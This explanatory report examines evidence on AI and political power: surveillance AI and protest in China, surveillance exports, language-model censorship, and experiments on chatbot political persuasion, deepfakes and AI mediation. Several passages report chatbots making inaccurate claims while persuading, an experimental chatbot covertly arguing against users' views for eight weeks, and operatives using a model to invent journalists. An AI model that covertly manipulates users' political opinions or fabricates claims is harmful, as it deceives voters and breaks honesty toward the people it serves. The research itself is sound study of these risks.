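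Frantz and colleagues compared each dictatorship with itself over time. An increase of one unit in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 percent. They used the previous year's ratings because experts score a year knowing how it ended. For example, Tunisia's repression score dropped sharply for 2011, after protesters had overthrown its president. In a same-year comparison, that drop could have looked like a cause of the protests when it was a result of them.

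The evidence on survival is much weaker. In a typical year, 3.7 percent of the dictatorships in the sample collapsed. Comparing different regimes, Frantz and colleagues estimated that one more unit of digital repression lowered this risk by about 1.3 percentage points. That would be a large effect, raising a regime's chance of lasting twenty years from 47 to 62 percent. But they found no clear effect using two other standard statistical methods. And when they tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, the estimate was close to zero.

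The comparison between regimes is hard to interpret because stable governments can also afford surveillance tools, while frightened ones may buy them because they expect to fall. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, digital capacity and type of regime, but could not adjust for everything that keeps a dictator in office. Governments don't adopt the internet at random either. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?*, found that regimes intent on preventing independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet.

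Comparing a regime with itself at different times controls for its permanent advantages. But only 41 regimes collapsed in seventeen years, and a moderate effect on survival could easily go undetected in so few cases.

Frantz and colleagues found that when dictatorships increased digital repression, torture and political killings also increased. In Egypt, for example, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

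In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu expect violence to fall in the longer run. In their game-theory model, governments and opposition groups each anticipate how the other will use new technology. Governments respond by spending more on preventive repression, such as surveillance and censorship, which stops groups from organising. With fewer mass protests, governments have fewer occasions for a massacre. Both findings could hold if a regime tortured more of the few people it considered dangerous while shooting fewer demonstrators. A fall in political killings is therefore poor evidence that a dictatorship has become more tolerant.

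### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these problems. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts protests, demands and threats from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

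Police bought the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Software may therefore have been taking over some of the work of people who might refuse an order, which is the danger described in the coup scenarios.

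Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, places with more AI might have more unrest even if the technology works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which changes the amount of unrest for reasons unrelated to the police.

When people in many cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them at home in one city while people in a dry city go out to protest. The researchers gathered 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Local weather predicted little by itself, but it helped predict local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested if weather that favoured unrest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI than in those whose police had bought less.

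An additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. For example, if the weather would otherwise have led to eight extra protests, it would lead to six. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. When police had bought cameras along with AI, the effect of the weather fell by about half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect.

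Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were a choice, and perhaps well-run prefectures both bought AI and dealt better with grievances. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which should also be a sign of a modern local government. Those purchases made no clear difference to unrest. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain the result either. These checks make it plausible that AI reduced unrest, though police might also have adopted other measures that do not appear in the contracts.

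Fewer local protests do not necessarily mean that a regime will last longer. Dragu and Lupu point out that most protests in China are small and directed at local officials. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest in prefectures over a few years, not the Communist Party's chance of staying in power, and they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The AI companies also benefited. In the two years after winning its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50 percent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The contracts may have helped by giving companies access to large amounts of police video, which they could use to train other software. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start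 exporting.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the only economic effect of repression is lost income, but in China, spending on repression helped an advanced industry grow. The researchers found no sign that other facial-recognition companies lost out, but they could not tell whether the same engineers and money would have produced more in a different field.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 of the deals and American companies in 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell this technology to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias.

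Many of these buyers seem to have wanted the technology for political control. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it made a deal with a Chinese company that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. These countries also bought more Chinese weapons when unrest rose, but not more of other advanced technologies from China. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest.

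Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest tended to have less fair elections by the end of the period. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused this. A leader who has decided to tighten his control might buy surveillance equipment, harass the opposition and order more weapons as part of the same plan. Countries that bought from American companies in similar circumstances showed a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain.

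Only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This difference is based on just the six countries that became consolidated democracies. If the imports had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

### Does the internet still help protesters?

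Phones help police find protesters, but they also help protesters find each other. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, as three of the main studies show.

| Study | Places and years | Measure of internet access | Result in autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruijgrok | More than 130 countries, 1990–2013 | Share of people online | More protests |
| Weidmann and Rød | 1,564 cities in 61 countries, 2005–2012 | Internet addresses in each city | Fewer protests begin, but those that do last longer and spread |
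| Kuznetsova and Tolbert | 151 countries, 1990–2020 | Share of people online; mobile subscriptions | More protests as more people went online, but only until 2010; mobile subscriptions still have a small effect |

Ruijgrok (2017), in *From the Web to the Streets*, argues that the internet should matter more in autocracies because people in democracies could already get information fairly freely. The internet makes organising easier, changes people's opinions of the government and helps potential protesters judge whether others will join them. As in a coup, these expectations matter because few people want to take the risk alone.

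Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found in *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019) that protests were less likely to begin in cities with more internet access. But according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they also found that once a protest had begun, the internet helped it continue and spread to other places.

Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling Temporal Dynamics*, attribute the disagreement to differences in the measures, countries and years studied, and in whether the studies compare cities or whole countries. Internet addresses show where the infrastructure is, but not how many people use it. A city full of government offices might have many addresses and few potential protesters.

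The studies also count different things, so both could be correct. Suppose that in a country with little internet access, ten protests begin in a year and each sets off one more elsewhere, making 20 in total. With better access, police prevent four of the original protests, but each of the other six sets off three more, making 24. A researcher who counted only the original protests would conclude that the internet helped the government, while one who counted all protests would conclude that it helped the opposition. The dictator would face fewer original protests but a greater danger that one of them spreads beyond the government's control.

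Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that until 2010, protests in non-democracies increased as more people went online, but between 2011 and 2020 they did not. They think governments learned to control the internet after protest movements in Iran, Russia and the Arab countries alarmed them. Russia, for example, left the internet relatively free until protesters used Facebook to organise large demonstrations in Moscow in 2011 and 2012.

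But their test of censorship only partly supports this explanation. Filtering, attacks on websites and shutdowns made little difference to the effect of internet access on protests. People may have evaded the controls with tools that disguise their location. Governments may also have relied more on propaganda or surveillance, which the test did not measure. A simpler possibility is that the first people to go online included most of the likely organisers, so each additional user mattered less.

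Even tight control of the internet may fail to make a government popular. *Illusion of Control* used data from 21 authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2015 and found that internet use increased hostility to the regime, whether or not the government strictly controlled it. In Malaysia, where online news sites gave the opposition a platform, the coalition that had governed since independence in 1957 lost the 2018 election.

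### The dictator's information problem

A dictator who frightens people has a harder time finding out what they think. Citizens who dislike him pretend to support him, and officials who fail report success. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the harvest so much that the government announced about 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million. The government took grain from the villages based on these false reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Free elections and a free press would have made such a mistake much harder to hide.

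AI could reduce this problem by letting a government observe what people do instead of asking them what they think. Satellite images can show whether a field has been planted, and software can detect growing anger in millions of messages. Frantz and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Chinese government leaves many online complaints about local corruption uncensored because they help it monitor its own officials. Surveillance could therefore make an autocracy better at governing as well as repressing.

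In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems with counties that had not yet done so. After introducing surveillance, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, but once he knows who they are, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

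An invented example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, ten of whom would organise a revolt. The ruler could keep the town quiet by giving everyone benefits worth $50, at a total cost of $50,000. Arresting someone costs $2,000, so with perfect information he could arrest all ten organisers for $20,000 and cancel the benefits. If his software instead identified 95 percent of the organisers but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else, he would have to arrest about 59 people for $118,000, and five in six of them would never have organised anything. Paying the benefits would be cheaper unless the false alarm rate fell below about 1.6 percent.

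The benefits ordinary people receive could therefore depend partly on how poorly the government's surveillance software works. This resembles the argument that rulers stop investing in people they no longer need, except that here rulers stop because they no longer fear the people. Xu's evidence comes from one country, whose central government closely supervises its counties. Still, it is some of the best evidence that surveillance changes what a government provides as well as whom it arrests.

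#### Can AI learn the truth from censored data?

Sceptics reply that AI learns from the same distorted information that misleads dictators. If people praise the government publicly out of fear, a language model trained on their posts will portray the government as popular. More data would not help if all of it came from frightened people.

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts tested part of this argument in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained one language system on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to government censorship, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The systems learned different associations with words such as "democracy" and "freedom", and software built on them differed in how favourably it rated news headlines about these subjects. Censorship had therefore affected the software's judgements through the text used to train it,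 without any change to its code.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could be dangerous because it could feed a ruler's own assumptions back to him and make them look scientific. If police believe that people from a certain region are disloyal and arrest many of them, software trained on the arrest records will identify people from that region as threats, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm the belief. Democracies can make the same mistake, but defendants, journalists and opposition politicians have more chances to expose it there.

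Censored data hampers some tasks much more than others. A facial-recognition system can identify a man at a demonstration even if he has never said what he really thinks of the government, which may be why police AI could reduce unrest in China. But predicting whether people would defend the regime in a crisis requires honest opinions that hardly anyone has written down. A dictator could therefore become very good at catching known opponents without knowing how many people agree with them.

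Successful repression could increase this ignorance. Some researchers whom Beraja and colleagues cite think reports of local unrest help China's central government identify local officials who govern badly. If police AI prevents protests, the central government loses that information.

A government could avoid some of the problem by training a model for its own officials on uncensored foreign text. It could also let citizens complain about local matters and punish only those who organise. Neither would be enough if officials were afraid to pass on what the system found, for example because they expected to lose their jobs for showing the president an accurate forecast of unrest.

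### Language models as censors and informants

Language models make censorship cheaper because they can classify messages by meaning. Older filters searched for forbidden words, which people could avoid by using nicknames or jokes. A model can detect that a story about a bad emperor is about the current president, and can check millions of posts this way without a large staff of censors.

In a February 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring Western social media. The users claimed in sales material that the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not establish whether any agency had used it. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models, including one that anyone can download, so a ban by an American company would not necessarily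 stop such users.

Controls that make a model politically safe can also make it less informative. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. A government can keep an unrestricted version for itself, but local officials, companies and researchers who use the public version will make decisions with worse information.

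State propaganda also affects models built elsewhere. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Hannah Waight and colleagues, 2025) found text from Chinese state media in training data. It also found that commercial models tended to describe governments that tightly control the media more favourably when users asked in those countries' languages. An autocracy can therefore influence what people learn from a foreign model without access to the company that made it.

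These studies examine what the tools do and how they answer. They do not measure protests, so they cannot show whether a dictatorship with language models lasts longer than one with ordinary censors. The Chinese contract data could help answer this once enough police departments have bought such models at different times.

### What evidence about autocracies implies for democracies

The statistics do not show that surveillance technology turns mature democracies into autocracies. The most direct test, by Beraja and colleagues, found no clear decline in election quality among 45 mature democracies that could buy Chinese surveillance AI. Mature democracies averaged about 18 import deals each from all countries, more than twice as many as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. A country can evidently own the technology and remain a democracy, at least for a decade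 or so.

But this test is a weak basis for reassurance about the United States, because American agencies can buy surveillance tools from American companies, and import data do not include those purchases. The study also measured elections, so it would have missed a government that held fair elections while monitoring journalists' sources. That possibility also arises in American disputes over surveillance.

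Democracies use digital repression, but Frantz and colleagues found that on average they use less than their technical capacity would allow. Dictatorships have only slightly more capacity but use it far more. This suggests that laws, courts and voters restrain democratic governments more than a lack of technology does. Those restraints vary widely between elected governments. The digital rights organisation Access Now counted 84 internet shutdowns in India in 2024, one fewer than in military-ruled Myanmar.

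Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise them. Identifying protesters deters them only if they expect punishment, and punishing a very large crowd is politically damaging even when software can identify everyone in it.

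Surveillance might do little to start democratic backsliding but make it harder to reverse, so the evidence matters most for democracies that have already begun to fail. Weak democracies were among the countries that bought surveillance AI in years of unrest, and the Chinese evidence suggests that such tools can reduce protest. Protest matters more once a leader has weakened the courts and made elections unfair, because citizens have fewer other ways to resist him.

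A democracy can still recover while its elections remain competitive. Poland's security services used the spyware Pegasus, which can read everything on a phone, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One of them was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019. The governing party won that election but lost power in 2023, and the new government's prosecutor general then told parliament the number of targets.

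## Experiments and election studies on AI and voters

Polish voters were able to vote out a government that had spied on its opponents partly because they could still make up their own minds about it. A chatbot that argued one party's case to millions of people might weaken that ability, and convincing fake videos might leave people unsure whether to believe an election result. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in very large experiments but have much less evidence about AI's effect on trust in election results.

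### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues.

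Leading commercial models moved the average opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them personal information about participants so they could tailor their arguments, as many people expect persuasive AI to do, added less than half a point on average.

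It also made the models less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed, with about 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to help persuade people, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

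These methods are also cheap. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, matching a leading commercial model from August 2024. By using such a model, a campaign could avoid any limits that large AI companies put on political persuasion.

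In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three elections. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the effect was about 10 points.

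News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reported that about one in ten Canadians and Poles changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 Americans. Americans had probably formed firmer opinions of their candidates, one of whom had already been president. Political polarisation makes voters harder to persuade, although it also harms American democracy.

In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. A chatbot could therefore mislead one party's supporters more than another's without anyone intending it.

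### Newer models and expert opponents

Chatbots have become more persuasive as the models have improved. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), they were about as effective as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. The chatbots raised support for this by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

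Chatbots are now also more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not clearly improve the debaters' results.

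The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a campaign talked to voters in spring, little of the effect would remain in November unless it talked to them again.

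Elections also depend on who votes, which opinion ratings don't measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Experiments on opinions could therefore underestimate how well AI gets a party's supporters to act, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

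### From the laboratory to the ballot box

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics, whereas a real campaign first has to get their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to do so in 2025 by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1 percent sent the chatbot at least two messages.

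A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company could do in secret. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

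In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would have shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did detect a small change of opinion.

Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Those who saw the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models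 reduces persuasive abilities* that chatbots persuade less when people think they are biased.

The experiment probably exaggerated people's exposure to the chatbot, since participants were paid to have ten conversations a week. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might work better than instructions alone.

The effect of a persuasive chatbot on an election depends heavily on how many voters use it. Consider two scenarios in a state with 5 million voters. In the first, a campaign advertises its chatbot to half the voters and gets the same response as the researchers did on Meta. A conversation with the chatbot still raises the party's support by 5 percentage points on election day, roughly the effect Chen and colleagues measured on immigration policy after five weeks. In the second, a company secretly slants a chatbot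 that 40 percent of voters use, and gets the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated.

| How voters encounter the AI | Voters exposed | Gain in support | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a persuasive conversation | 5,000,000 | 5 points | 250,000 |
| A campaign advertises its chatbot | about 22,000 | 5 points | about 1,100 |
| A company slants a popular chatbot | 2,000,000 | 1 point | 20,000 |

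The campaign's 1,100 votes would matter only in an extremely close election, such as Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. The other party could advertise its own chatbot. If that chatbot were equally persuasive and reached as many people, the two efforts would cancel out.

The company would gain far more votes, even with a much weaker effect, because it already has an audience, and neither party could respond in kind without a popular chatbot of its own. The estimate of 20,000 is probably too high for a presidential race, because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income. Americans may also be harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles, but a small shift in a few states can decide a presidential election. In 2020, about 43,000 votes across three states separated Joe Biden from a tie in the Electoral College.

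Even if both parties have equally good AI, its suppliers could gain power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders could detect some abuses by regularly asking each chatbot the same political questions and comparing its answers over time. This would be harder if the chatbot gave different answers to different users.

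Campaigns had little financial reason to replace advertisements with chatbots in 2025. Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by online video advertisement. But they assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while an advertisement would be only 1 percent as effective, the most pessimistic guess among the 12 experts they surveyed. With the median guess of 14 percent, winning a vote by advertisement would cost only about $7. Newer models are more persuasive, but not by enough to close that gap.

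### Deepfakes and invented reporters

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with fabricated evidence of fraud and with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections that year. These counts suggest that AI was a small part of election misinformation in 2024, but they don't measure its effect on votes and they leave out private messages.

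An influence campaign can also damage an election if officials annul the result because they believe manipulation occurred, even when no one knows how many votes it changed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. AI's role in the campaign is unclear.

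AI was much more visible in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements by October. Spending on them exceeded $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

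James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that, after their party lost races at every level, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. These results show that deepfakes don't reliably defeat a candidate, but they don't rule out an effect, because Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, and his party did well across the country.

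AI can also help a small group pose as many people. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI could stop this operation because the operatives used its own model.

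### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Most people rarely ask chatbots about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, concerned elections or voting. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 conversations. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reported that the share of political conversations had risen by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May.

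If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 10,000 recommendations a week. More people get election information from AI search summaries than from chatbots. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI summary of search results.

People who ask for a recommendation may also be unusually willing to follow it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat. This kind of advice probably matters most in local races and primaries, where voters know little about the candidates and can't choose by party. The presidential experiments may therefore underestimate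 its effect in those races.

### Do voters still believe what they see?

Even if deepfakes change few votes, they could make people doubt genuine evidence. A politician caught on video taking a bribe could claim that the video was fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. False denials of video evidence may become more effective as people see more convincing fake videos.

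Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That effect is larger than the one open conversation had on views about basic income in their own study. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

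None of these studies measured whether AI changed how many people accepted the result of a real election. After the 2020 presidential election, most Republicans told pollsters that Biden had not won legitimately, although deepfakes played almost no part in the dispute. They had heard this claim from Trump and other politicians they trusted. AI could give such politicians more convincing false evidence, but they could already persuade many Americans to reject a legitimate result.

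### AI as a mediator

AI could also help citizens reach agreement by summarising many arguments quickly. For *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system to do this and tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group and predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the highest-ranked statement, and the AI revised it.

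Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to move closer together after the discussion. The most successful statements included the minority's objections as well as the majority's view. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly that was representative of the British population.

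In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the issue, which suggests that AI can reduce hostility without steering people toward a particular opinion.

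Taiwan has connected AI-supported discussion to a law. In March 2024, about 450 citizens discussed online fraud in small video groups. Software managed the discussion and helped summarise it. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with stricter rules for online advertisements. The government had organised the discussion and wanted to act on fraud, so the case doesn't show that citizens could use such a process to make an unwilling government listen.

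These results share a problem with the persuasion experiments, because a citizens' assembly also has to persuade busy people to take part. Participants in experiments were usually paid, and people who volunteer for a public discussion may be more patient than the average voter. An AI mediator also has some power over the outcome, since it chooses which objections to include. A group could guard against this by approving the final statement itself and letting members see what the AI left out.

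### The slower dangers

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) think the attention to elections has distracted people from more serious problems. They predict that AI will replace some political communication, concentrate wealth and power until only the appearance of democracy remains, and further weaken sources of reliable news.

There are early signs that AI is changing communication between politicians and citizens. For a 2023 study, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, who answered messages written by an early language model almost as often as those written by people. If legislators learn that most of their mail could be written by AI, they may start to ignore all of it, including letters from real constituents. Campaigns have also begun to target chatbots. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now,"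 said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative campaign research group, as quoted by Xinhua. His organisation studies which sources chatbots cite about candidates, and a progressive group offers similar help to campaigns on the left.

A campaign might likewise ask an AI model how voters would answer a poll instead of paying to interview them. The model could reproduce opinions people have already expressed but miss a new grievance that nobody has written about yet. A politician who relied on it would be in a similar position to a dictator who learns about his people from censored data.

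The prediction about wealth and power depends mostly on whether citizens lose their bargaining power, which persuasion experiments can't test. The experiments do show one way wealth could become political influence, because whoever controls a popular chatbot reaches voters without buying their attention. AI companies also spent heavily on the midterms by conventional means.

The evidence about news is stronger. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15 percent of those that did not. The two kinds of search may have involved different questions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. News websites that lose visitors also lose advertising income and potential subscribers, and somebody has to report the facts that chatbots repeat.

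Losing local reporters can make government worse even if nobody believes anything false. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments paid more to borrow after a newspaper in their county closed, apparently because nobody was watching how they spent the money. Newspapers were closing for many years before chatbots appeared, so AI would speed up an existing decline.

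Experiments could easily miss such changes. They compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who did not, but both groups live in the same country and read the same shrinking newspapers. Comparisons between countries would be more useful. The United States looks more exposed than most rich democracies. It spends very little public money on news, and in July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. American journalism is therefore unusually dependent on companies that need people to visit their websites.

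## Field evidence from states with weak institutions

American towns may be losing the reporters who watched how officials spent public money. Many poorer countries never had enough reporters, auditors, engineers or judges, and AI might do jobs there that nobody does now. Economists have run randomised trials of digital tools in these countries for about two decades, so the evidence on this question is better than on most others about AI and government. However, most of it concerns much simpler tools than language models.

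### Why weak states might gain the most

Weak states have few skilled people, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise. In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank puts its hopes in "small AI", cheap tools that can work by text message or voice call where electricity and internet access are limited. A nurse could ask about an unusual rash, or a farmer about the weather. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

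Governments could also use AI to monitor officials and contractors at low cost. Suppose a ministry pays for 1,000 road repairs a year and has enough engineers to inspect 100 of them. A contractor saves $20,000 by laying the asphalt too thin and owes a $100,000 fine if caught. With a one-in-ten chance of inspection, the expected fine is $10,000, so cheating is profitable. If software checked photographs and invoices for the other 900 repairs and caught half the cheats, the chance of detection would rise to 55 percent. The expected fine would then be $55,000, more than the contractor saves by cheating, and the ministry wouldn't need to hire more engineers.

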